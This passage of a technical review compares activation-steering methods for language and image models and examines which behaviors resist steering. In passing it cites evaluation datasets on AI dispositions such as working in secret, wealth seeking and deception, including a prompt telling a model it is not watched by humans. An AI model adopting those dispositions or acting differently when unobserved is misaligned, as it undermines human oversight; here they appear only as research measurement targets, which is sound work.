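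Among the read-out methods, difference in means steered best, scoring more than twice as high as the probe and almost twice as high as the better version of PCA. The probe steered no better than PCA, despite being one of the best detectors. Researchers found a similar gap between detection and steering in 2023, when they compared several methods in Llama 2 7B using pairs of sentences about more and less pleasant events. Logistic regression was best at identifying the more pleasant sentence, with about 83 percent accuracy, but it steered noticeably worse than the other methods in later layers.

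Even difference in means averaged only 0.239, the score a method would get if about one response in eight were perfect and the rest scored 0. Steering at the earlier of the two layers worked better in both models. In the 9B model, for example, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

### Training a vector to steer

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means because it uses the model's output during training, so its vector has to both detect the concept and make the model write about it. Like the other methods, it produces a single vector w, and its detection score for an activation h is h·w, or zero if that is negative. During training, it averages the highest detection scores in the text, multiplies w by this average and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts w to raise the probability the model gives to the positive examples,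 while a penalty pushes the remaining detection scores toward zero.

ReFT-r1 can't be computed from recorded activations alone, so it isn't a read-out method in the sense used here. But it found directions in the Gemma models that steer much better than the difference in means, at the same layers and with the same data. A low score for difference in means therefore doesn't rule out that another single direction would work.

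A vector trained on the model's output can still steer badly. Wu and colleagues also trained one only to make the positive examples more probable, without the detection part, and it had the lowest steering score of any method, 0.026.

### Choosing a direction from a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoders steered worse than difference in means, even though the concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own directions. Some of those labels may be wrong or too shallow. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

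Wu and colleagues also gave the sparse autoencoders the same labeled data as the other methods. They picked the direction that best detected the concept in the training examples, ignoring the labels attached to the directions themselves. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score barely changed, going from 0.165 to 0.157. A direction that responds strongly to text about bridges may therefore not make the model write about them.

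Selecting directions by their effect on the model's output would be more promising. The main comparison didn't include this approach, so its scores apply to two ways of choosing a direction from a sparse autoencoder, not to everything the autoencoder contains.

### A second test with new data

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The paper took concepts and judge instructions from AxBench but created new training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without it, so the examples are proper contrastive pairs. In AxBench's original data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a difference in means could partly reflect the difference between the two models' writing styles.

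The next table compares the results at layer 20, which both studies used in both models. The 2025 figures are AxBench's overall scores. The 2026 figures are increases in the same score over the unsteered model, measured on English instructions for 50 concepts.

| Method | 2B, 2025 | 2B, 2026 | 9B, 2025 | 9B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
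| PCA of positive examples | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder, by label | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, by detection | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

Difference in means again scored highest among the read-out methods. Its scores hardly changed, which suggests that writing style had not been its main problem in 2025. The sparse autoencoders scored less than half as high as before. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues chose a single steering strength for each method, while Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept. If the best strength varies a lot between directions, a shared strength will be wrong for many of them.

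The amount of data also affects the comparison with ReFT-r1. In a separate test with only 24 examples per concept, difference in means raised the 9B model's score by 0.21 and ReFT-r1 raised it by 0.23, so the trained method had almost no advantage. Both gains were small in the 2B model, at 0.03 for difference in means and 0.10 for ReFT-r1. Averaging needs fewer examples than training, so a researcher with only a few dozen may have little reason to train a vector.

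Yang and colleagues also tested the same vectors on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference in means kept 88 percent of its English improvement in the 9B model but only 46 percent in the 2B model. The concept still appeared about as often in the other languages, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

### Prompting as a baseline

The prompting baseline outperformed every steering method in the 2025 comparison. A language model wrote a short prompt telling Gemma to bring the concept into its answers, and the researchers placed this prompt before each instruction. Prompting had no adjustable strength, so the researchers gave it one attempt, compared with 14 for most steering methods.

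AxBench's task suits prompting. The prompts are instructions to mention the concept even if it seems out of place, and the judge then checks whether the response mentions it. Chat models are trained to follow such instructions, and a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to name. Prompting may do worse with behaviors that are hard to describe or that a model has been trained to avoid, but AxBench provides little evidence about those.

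By 2026, some trained steering methods had caught up with prompting on the AxBench score. The best in Yang and colleagues' tests was A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte had designed to imitate a prompt's effect. It steers in every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. It improved the overall score by 0.95 in the 2B model and 1.18 in the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting.

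The AxBench score covers relevance and fluency but not other damage to the model, so Yang and colleagues measured how steering affected eleven things, including fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. They divided the deterioration on each measure by the width of its scale, then averaged the eleven results. An average of 0.10 means that the model's results worsened by a tenth of the scale on average.

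At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR averaged 0.11 in the 2B model and 0.12 in the 9B model. No activation steering method, at any strength, made the concept more prominent than prompting did without doing more damage. Stronger steering generally did more damage. The read-out methods and sparse autoencoders tended to offer a worse trade-off than methods that train on the model's output.

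This result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of cases, no method beat prompting on both counts when every set was equally likely. That figure fell to 89 percent for the 2B model and 92 percent for the 9B model when they put most of the weight on a few measures. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

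The overall scores also rely on a language model's ratings. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 responses each. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. The model was therefore roughly as reliable as an individual rater, which is moderate at best. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random errors in the ratings but not a consistent bias toward one method's style of text.

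### Image models

A benchmark for image models gives a different ranking. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, computed concept vectors from the final activations of three models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and used them to remove concepts. If v has length 1, removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h becomes h − (h·v)v

Removing a concept involves no steering strength, and the vector's original length makes no difference, so the methods can differ only in the direction they find. These models produce a single activation for the whole image, so the researchers didn't have to choose among tokens. They could check the results against known labels rather than rely on a language model as judge.

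One test used photographs of celebrities with labels for 39 attributes, such as smiling or bald. The researchers removed each attribute from photographs that didn't show it, then checked whether a separate classifier could still tell men from women. Ideally, its accuracy wouldn't change. The table shows the results for DINOv2, including those for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

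| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 |
| PCA of activations | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| PCA of paired differences | 0.56 | 2.8 |

The linear classifiers detected the attributes best and did almost no damage, while difference in means did the most damage, probably because attributes in the photographs are correlated. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks baldness and the second tracks whether the person is a man. Bald celebrities are mostly men, so the difference in means might be (1, 0.8). Removing that direction from the activation of a man with hair, (0, 1), gives about (−0.49, 0.61). The second number has fallen by more than a third, so removing "bald" has erased information about the person's sex. A classifier can avoid this if the first number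 is enough to detect baldness, because using the second would then add little.

Measurements of the vectors support this explanation. For a typical attribute, the difference-in-means vector had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the closest vector for another attribute, compared with 0.17 for the linear SVM vector. On images of skin lesions, the classifiers again did less damage, about 2 percentage points compared with 9 for difference in means.

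Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested mean-centering by subtracting the average over all examples, with and without the concept, from the average over those with it. The results were identical to those for difference in means, as expected when centering changes only the vector's length.

Sparse autoencoders helped only when their directions were carefully selected. A difference in means computed from all of an autoencoder's scores did about as much damage to the celebrity classifier (16.2 points) as an ordinary difference in means. Another method used a classifier to select 16 of the autoencoder's directions, then fitted a second classifier to those alone. It reduced the damage to 0.42 points, with a detection score of 0.85. Logistic regression achieved similar results without an autoencoder, so the extra training brought no clear benefit here.

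The ranking reversed in another test, where Zaigrajew and colleagues computed the vectors from pairs of images that were identical except for a watermark. They chose watermarks that confused the models, such as a "husky" watermark on pictures of cats, and measured how much of the lost accuracy they could restore by using the vectors to remove the watermark's effect. With SigLIP and the husky watermark, PCA of paired differences restored 96 percent, difference in means 89 percent, the linear SVM 61 percent and logistic regression 51 percent. The order was nearly the same with a "church" watermark on pictures of goldfish, where logistic regression restored only 34 percent.

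PCA of paired differences was the worst detector of celebrity attributes but the best remover of watermarks. For the celebrities, the researchers had to pair photographs at random, so the differences contained everything that distinguishes one person from another. The watermark pairs differed in almost nothing but the watermark. PCA of the activations themselves, which ignores the pairing, made the watermark problem worse. Zaigrajew and colleagues credit it with the best removal of corruptions such as noise and blur, but the benefit was small. With one type of noise, it restored about 7 percent of the lost accuracy, compared with about 4 percent for difference in means.

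### Why the rankings differ

How well the pairs are matched explains much of the disagreement between classifiers and difference in means. With matched pairs, unrelated features should cancel out of the difference in means, and the classifier's tilt away from them only makes steering less precise. When they don't cancel, as with baldness and sex, the tilt can correct the resulting error. Difference in means is therefore the better starting point for researchers with well-matched text. Those with unmatched examples have a reason to try a classifier too, particularly for removing a concept.

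The same responses can rank differently depending on how they are scored. In the 9B Gemma model, ReFT-r1 raised Yang and colleagues' concept rating by 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.08 for prompting. But it lowered the relevance rating by 0.91 points, compared with 0.04 for prompting, so prompting did much better on the combined score. Im and Li's ratings of open-ended answers covered only the target behavior, so a vector would have lost no points for making the answers less relevant.

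Tuning matters most in Im and Li's experiment, where the length of the vectors and the narrow range of strengths probably worsened the results of both PCA and the classifier. But difference in means also beat both methods on AxBench, where the vectors had equal length and there were more strengths to choose from, so better tuning probably wouldn't remove its whole advantage.

All the language models in these comparisons are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Prompting improved more than difference in means from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Layer 20 is also about three-quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model.

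The table below lists the best read-out method in each comparison, leaving out prompting and methods that train on the model's output.

| Study | Models | Task | Best read-out method | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li | Llama 2 7B chat | Multiple-choice questions on seven behaviors | Difference in means | Pairs, layer and range of strengths, but not vector length |
| Im and Li | Llama 2 7B chat | Open-ended answers on the same behaviors | Difference in means on four, classifier on three | Pairs, layer and a strength of 1 or −1, but not vector length |
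| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Adding one of 500 concepts to an answer | Difference in means | Examples, layers, vector length and number of strengths tried |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | The same task with new training data | Difference in means | Examples and layer, with one tuned strength per method |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | DINOv2 | Removing attributes from real photographs | Linear SVM | Examples and layer, with no strength to tune |
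| Zaigrajew and colleagues | SigLIP | Removing watermarks, with matched pairs | PCA of paired differences | Examples and layer, with no strength to tune |

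## Which behaviors fail to respond to steering?

The average result over hundreds of concepts can look good even if many of them barely respond to steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models toward 40 behaviors and examined the results for each behavior and for the individual questions within it. Some vectors worked well on most questions, but many pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

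### Steerability as a slope

Most of the 40 datasets came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that researchers generated with a language model in 2022. They cover political and religious views, personality traits, beliefs about being an AI, and tendencies such as wealth seeking. A typical question asks whether the model would make a certain statement about working in secret, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. In other datasets, the options are full sentences. Tan and colleagues used 40 percent of each behavior's 1,000 questions to compute the vector, 10 percent to choose settings and the remaining half for testing.

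The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, both old and weak by current standards. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations at the answer letter, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, and added it at the last prompt token, at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. They tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

For each question and strength, they recorded the logit difference:

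m = logit(answer that shows the behavior) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Here, m is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. If these two answers are the only candidates, the probability of the one that shows the behavior is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so m = 0 means 50 percent. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m against the steering strength. A slope of 0.5 means that each extra unit of strength raises m by 0.5, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

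Suppose a test has two questions, and the unsteered model is undecided on both. The slope of the logit difference against steering strength is 0.8 on the first question and −0.5 on the second. Steering at a strength of 1 raises the probability of the intended answer from 50 to 69 percent on the first question and lowers it from 50 to 38 percent on the second, which makes the second an anti-steerable example. Fitting a line to the averaged logit differences gives a slope of 0.15, the average of the two. A vector with a weak effect on both questions could give the same slope, so the average doesn't show the strong effect on the first question or the reversed effect on the second.

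### Behaviors at both ends

One behavior that steered well was willingness to adopt a goal neither more nor less dangerous than the model's current one. The slopes for individual questions varied a lot but formed a single cluster around a high median. Myopic reward, a preference for short-term gains, steered poorly. Its median slope was low, and its questions split into two clusters some distance from the median. In some datasets with this pattern, one cluster had negative slopes.

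When almost half of the questions are anti-steerable (steering moves their answers in the wrong direction), the vector hardly predicts which way an answer will move. A later study of 36 datasets, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that 3 to 50 percent of questions were anti-steerable, depending on the dataset. It also tested different prompt formats for computing the vectors, and a significant share of questions was anti-steerable with every format.

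To check whether a poor choice of layer caused the failures, Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers on the worst datasets. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths didn't alter the overall pattern either. They used only difference in means to read out the vectors, so their findings apply only to that method.

### Biases toward an answer format

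Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomized which letter stood for the behavior, and whether "Yes" or "No" did where those were the options, so neither the letter nor the word should have influenced the vector. But the vectors often worked much better when the intended answer was one particular letter or word. Willingness to adopt a neutral goal was easier to steer when the intended answer was B, while a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model was easier when it was A. Steering toward "Yes" tended to work better than steering toward "No", though not in every dataset.

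Suppose each unit of steering strength pushes the logit difference 0.2 toward the behavior and 0.4 toward whichever answer is labeled B. The slope is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 when B is the intended answer and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 when A is. If A and B are each the intended answer half the time, half of the questions are anti-steerable, even though the vector does capture some of the behavior and the average slope is 0.2.

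Balanced training data keeps the average difference between an A and a B out of the vector, but it can't make the later layers respond equally in both cases. Correcting for a model's bias toward one letter, another standard remedy, doesn't help either, because it shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every steering strength and leaves the slope unchanged.

These two biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so answer format can't be the only cause.

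A behavior that fails to steer on multiple-choice questions might still steer in ordinary text, where the model doesn't have to choose between letters. Tan and colleagues defend the multiple-choice test because earlier studies generally found that its results agreed with those from written answers. But in Im and Li's experiments, difference in means steered refusal well on multiple-choice questions and hardly at all in written answers.

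### The same behaviors fail in different models

Largely the same behaviors were easy to steer in both models, even though the models differ in size, design and training data. The rank correlation between their steerability scores was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers later added Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and again found high correlations between every pair of models. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

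However, every model answered the same questions about each behavior, so steering would fail in all of them if the questions were badly written, even if the behavior were easy to steer. The correlation makes it less likely that the failures are quirks of one model, but it doesn't show that the behaviors themselves are hard to steer.

Vectors also have to work under prompts other than the ones used to compute them. To test this, the researchers added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or before the question. They then applied vectors computed with one kind of prompt to another, including cases where the system prompt used to compute the vector conflicted with the user's instruction during the test.

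Behaviors that steered well under the original prompt usually did so under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average the vectors had less effect under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviors they transferred badly. Agreement between the two models also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59.

Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was weak, with the difference in behavior correlating with transfer success at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The result is still unwelcome, because people usually want steering to produce behavior that the model doesn't already show.

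One of the published instructions appears to be reversed. The instruction meant to encourage the belief that AI is *not* an existential threat tells the model that AI systems are very likely to pose one. An error in one dataset out of 40 would hardly change the correlations, but that dataset's transfer result may be wrong.

### Four results that researchers call unsteerable

A paper that describes a concept as unsteerable may be reporting any of four results, and each calls for a different response.

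In the simplest kind of failure, the output stays the same at every steering strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that vectors for concepts related to parity (whether a number is odd or even) typically changed the target probability by less than 0.01. A vector for continents raised it by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering at the wrong layer can also have no effect, as happened with factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

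A steering vector that strengthens a behavior on some inputs and weakens it on others can seem to have no effect, because the changes cancel in the average. Detecting this requires measuring how the behavior changes with steering strength on each input, which few studies report. If the reversals follow a pattern, such as which letter labels the answer, a researcher may be able to correct for it or use the vector only where it works.

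Steering sometimes changes a concept other than the intended one, as when the vectors for appropriateness mostly changed whether a model complied with requests. Xu and Sun (2026) tested for this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* by comparing each vector with one computed the same way for a competing concept. Their main pair was Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

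They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each framework, they recorded activations under an instruction to apply it and under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then computed vectors from these activations by difference in means, PCA and logistic regression. A larger Qwen model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework, regardless of which framework the vector was for.

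Prompting for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning raised the requested framework's score and lowered the other's, with a combined difference of 0.75 to 1 point. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect on both scores. Even at the highest strength in the main experiment, they differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

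The vectors themselves suggest why. Let *s* be the average of the two vectors and *d* half their difference, so that

v(Kantian) = s + d

v(utilitarian) = s − d

The part that distinguishes the frameworks, *d*, accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. If the two vectors have equal length, *d* is at right angles to the shared part, *s*, and the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part closely resembled the effect of a general request to apply some ethical framework. Comparing the Kantian vector only with unsteered answers or random vectors could therefore have made it look successful.

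The main test used fairly low steering strengths, at most half the natural length of the difference in means, and none of the vectors raised its own framework's score by a useful amount. But even at twice the natural length, the two vectors moved both scores in the same direction. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, were much less similar in direction and moved the text toward the intended tone. The main test used only eight moral situations, although 24 more gave the same result at the highest strength used in that test.

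In the fourth kind of failure, the effect appears only once the text has broken down. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, had a language model classify 1.4 million steered answers as lacking the concept, coherent and containing the concept, or too damaged to address the question. As the steering strength increased, fewer answers lacked the concept and more were damaged, so the success rate rose and then fell. For some concepts, the range of strengths that worked was so narrow that a researcher who tried only a few could miss it.

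*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a different steering method on four models and 12 topics. "Body" was the hardest topic, with steering succeeding in 7 of 16 attempts. Words for body parts appeared only when the steering was strong enough to also break the sentence.

Under Fan and colleagues' categories, an answer would count as lacking the concept if it stayed the same, moved in the wrong direction or showed a different concept. Telling these three results apart requires scores for individual inputs and for neighboring concepts.

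### Fifty behaviors in free-form text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether the type of behavior predicts whether steering succeeds. They chose 50 behaviors in five categories: personality traits, misaligned behavior such as deception, personas such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting such as capital letters.

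For each behavior, they paired five prompts that encouraged it and five that did not with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples. They computed a difference in means at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 on the behavior, on coherence and on relevance to the question. The ratings for the behavior, compared with those from prompting the same model, were as follows:

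| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for double spacing but often scored below prompting for capital letters. Among the misaligned behaviors, steering toward hallucination scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. Prompting may do badly there because developers train chat models to avoid making things up.

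Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model. That model might already score highly on traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, in which case a score of 90.8 may represent little change.

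The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which categories steered best. In its experiment on steering strength, personas and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower. In the later comparison, personality traits ranked first. The only finding common to both is that public figures steered poorly.

Steering also damaged the text in ways the behavior ratings don't reflect. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Many answers that displayed the right trait must have ignored the question, which makes them poor results for most purposes, even if they sound convincingly like a pirate.

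For the vegan persona, vectors from more examples worked at higher strengths before the text deteriorated, so some of the low scores might improve with more examples. They might also improve at another layer, since the researchers steered only at layer 15. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviors would score well (correlation −0.05).

### General traits and exact wording

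*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how a concept's level of detail affects steering. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language. In each area, some concepts describe a general aim, some a manner of expression, and some an exact piece of wording. For sentiment, a model might have to sound enthusiastic, use celebratory emphasis, or include the word "hooray".

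The next table shows results for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B. The score runs from 0 to 4 and combines whether the concept is present, how fluent the output is and how well it follows the instruction. Each row averages the scores for eight concepts.

| Type of concept | Unsteered | Difference in means | Trained vector | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | 1.61 | 2.92 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| Manner of expression | 1.40 | 2.68 | 2.53 | 3.39 |
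| Exact wording | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |

Steering with difference-in-means vectors worked well for general aims but barely worked for exact wording. The same drop appeared for personality and features of language, and in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But a vector trained on examples of the desired output partly succeeded with exact wording in all three models, though it worked less well in Qwen and Llama. The failure is therefore at least partly due to the difference-in-means method.

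Fan and colleagues found a similar divide across 150 concepts in three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Steering with difference in means succeeded in 9 to 12 percent of attempts for formatting, such as uppercase or emojis, compared with 21 to 30 percent for habits such as asking a clarifying question and 20 to 27 percent for personas and topics. Linear probes also did worse on formatting. The percentages are low partly because they include every strength tried, many far too weak or too strong. The researchers excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, so behavior present before steering can't explain these differences, as it could for the personality score in Bas and Novak's study.

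Steering might work poorly for formatting because researchers add the same vector at every token. A caring tone should run through the whole answer, but an emoji should appear only once or twice. In one example, a model steered too strongly toward emojis wrote little else. Uppercase text doesn't fit this explanation, since it should also be uniform. Precise tasks may need another kind of vector. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* reports that function vectors did better on tasks that demand precision, while a rival method was better at shifting behavior.

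### Does any class of concept fail consistently?

The following table sets the concepts side by side. The scores come from different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Concept | Model | Method | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a neutral goal | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B | Difference in means, multiple choice | Steered well, but better when the answer was B | Tan and colleagues |
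| Preferring short-term reward | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B | Difference in means, multiple choice | Low median, with two clusters of inputs | Tan and colleagues |
| Personality traits | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference in means | 90.8 of 100, unsteered score not given | Bas and Novak |
| Public figures | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference in means | 51.4 of 100, against 89.1 for prompting | Bas and Novak |
| General personality aims | Gemma 2 9B | Difference in means | Rose from 0.58 to 3.10 of 4 | Xu and colleagues |
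| Exact wording for sentiment | Gemma 2 9B | Difference in means | Almost no effect, but a trained vector partly worked | Xu and colleagues |
| Formatting | Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | 12% success, against 27 to 30% for other concepts | Fan and colleagues |
| Kantian or utilitarian ethics | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3.5 9B | Difference in means, PCA, classifier | Both vectors moved both frameworks alike | Xu and Sun |
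| Continent | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Steering vector | Probability rose by 0.77 | *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* |
| "Weapon" as a topic | Four models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | Changes to selected activation numbers | Failed in one model, always worked in two | *The Signs Were Always There* |

Steering toward exact formatting or wording comes closest to failing consistently, at least with difference in means and probes, though it did work for double spacing. Broader aspects of style respond well to steering. General features of language, such as redundancy, scored 2.98 out of 4 on SteerEval.

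Studies of personality steering report different results. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells from the same year, in which directions for the five main personality traits detected those traits well but steered them less well. SteerEval offers better evidence of success than Bas and Novak's study because it reports the unsteered score. But its personality concepts include some outside those five traits, such as autonomy, so its result doesn't directly conflict with Frising and Balcells's.

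Steering worked poorly for public figures in the only study that tested them as a group, which used one model and one layer. The evidence on personas is less clear, because the accounts in that study conflict and Fan and colleagues found a relatively high success rate for personas and topics. Results also varied among factual concepts, with steering working strongly for continent and hardly at all for parity.

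Value-laden concepts appear harder to steer than tone or sentiment in several tests, though values may not be the cause. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which steers with a matrix instead of a vector, reports a win ratio of 0.72 for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B and 0.60 for political leaning. The ratio was even lower, at 0.57, for depression, which is not a value.

The published record as a whole looks much more favorable. Wehner and colleagues counted the papers that had tried to steer each type of concept:

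| Type of concept | Papers in which steering failed |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | 4 of 15 |
| High-level behavior, such as honesty | 8 of 64 |
| Values and goals | 1 of 8 |
| Knowledge and beliefs | 1 of 10 |
| Language and style | 0 of 10 |
| Topic or content of the text | 0 of 8 |
| Grammar and other linguistic features | 0 of 6 |

They warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures. Success here also means only that a vector significantly improved on the unsteered model. A vector can do that while changing a neighboring concept or having the opposite effect on many inputs, so the seven successes for values and goals don't contradict what Xu and Sun found.

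Results conflict even for a single behavior. Panickssery and colleagues steered sycophancy, but Wehner and colleagues list two later papers that failed to reproduce this. Wehner and colleagues also list two successes for short-term reward, which split into two clusters in the 40-dataset study. These results can all be correct because a vector can shift a model's average behavior while working on only some inputs.

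The type of concept is therefore a poor predictor of whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats predicting steerability from a description of the behavior alone as a long-term goal.

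## Why do some concepts fail, and can failure be predicted?

The activations used to build a concept's vector may predict steering success better than the type of concept does. Researchers have found several possible causes of failure in these activations. The contrastive pairs may point in different directions, the activations with and without the concept may overlap, or the later layers may not turn the direction into output. The concept may also interfere with others or need more than one direction.

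### Pairs that point in different directions

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues compared behaviors that steered reliably in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with behaviors that didn't. They used 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had tested, and computed each steering vector from 250 contrastive pairs at layer 13. For every pair, they measured the cosine similarity between that pair's difference in activations and the steering vector, which is the average difference across pairs. Directional agreement is the average of these similarities.

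Suppose the four pairs for one behavior have the differences (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. For another behavior, the differences are (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). These also have length 5, but their average is only (0.5, 0). Their cosine similarities with it are 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.6, so the directional agreement, which is the mean of these, is 0.1. Adding (0.5, 0) moves two of the negative activations toward their positive partners and the other two away from theirs. If the model's answers change accordingly, half of the questions are anti-steerable.

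The real datasets showed this pattern. Agreement was high for the six most steerable behaviors. For the six least steerable, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Behaviors with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both relationships were statistically significant.

In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, where the differences largely canceled out in the average. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, directional agreement is the inverse of this ratio, so these figures correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 for the easiest behaviors and below 0.25 for the hardest.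 The spread of the lengths, relative to their average, was similar in easy and hard datasets, which suggests that inconsistent direction is the main problem.

But a shorter vector also steers less at the same strength. In the example, a strength of 1 moves activations by 4 units for one behavior and by 0.5 for the other. Part of the correlation between agreement and effect size may therefore come from differences in vector length. The share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence, since lengthening a vector usually doesn't reverse its effect.

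The thesis concludes from the low agreement that a single direction doesn't represent these behaviors well, but noise could also cause low agreement. If every pair differed by 1 unit along a concept's direction and by 2 units in a random direction at right angles to it, each difference would have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the concept's direction. Averaging enough pairs would still recover the right direction.

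The failures are unlikely to come from using too few pairs. For most behaviors, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the one computed from 500. Vectors for the more steerable behaviors converged with fewer pairs.

### Different prompts, similar results

A vector could also fail because its training prompts don't bring out the behavior well. To test this, Braun and colleagues made seven types of prompt by combining three options: ending with an answer letter, adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and adding five worked examples. They tested all the resulting vectors on questions in the same format.

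For the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles. Vectors from every prompt type still moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. But depending on the prompt type, the answers to 29 to 43 percent of questions moved the wrong way.

The same behaviors tended to be easy or hard to steer with every prompt type, and the correlation between prompt types was above 0.8 in many cases. Results for individual questions were much less consistent. Vectors from the five worked examples alone often worked on different questions than the other vectors did.

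Braun's thesis takes this as evidence that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behavior, and that better training data can't fix it. The results support the first claim but don't establish the second. All seven types used the same questions and changed only what surrounded them, so a better set of questions might still help.

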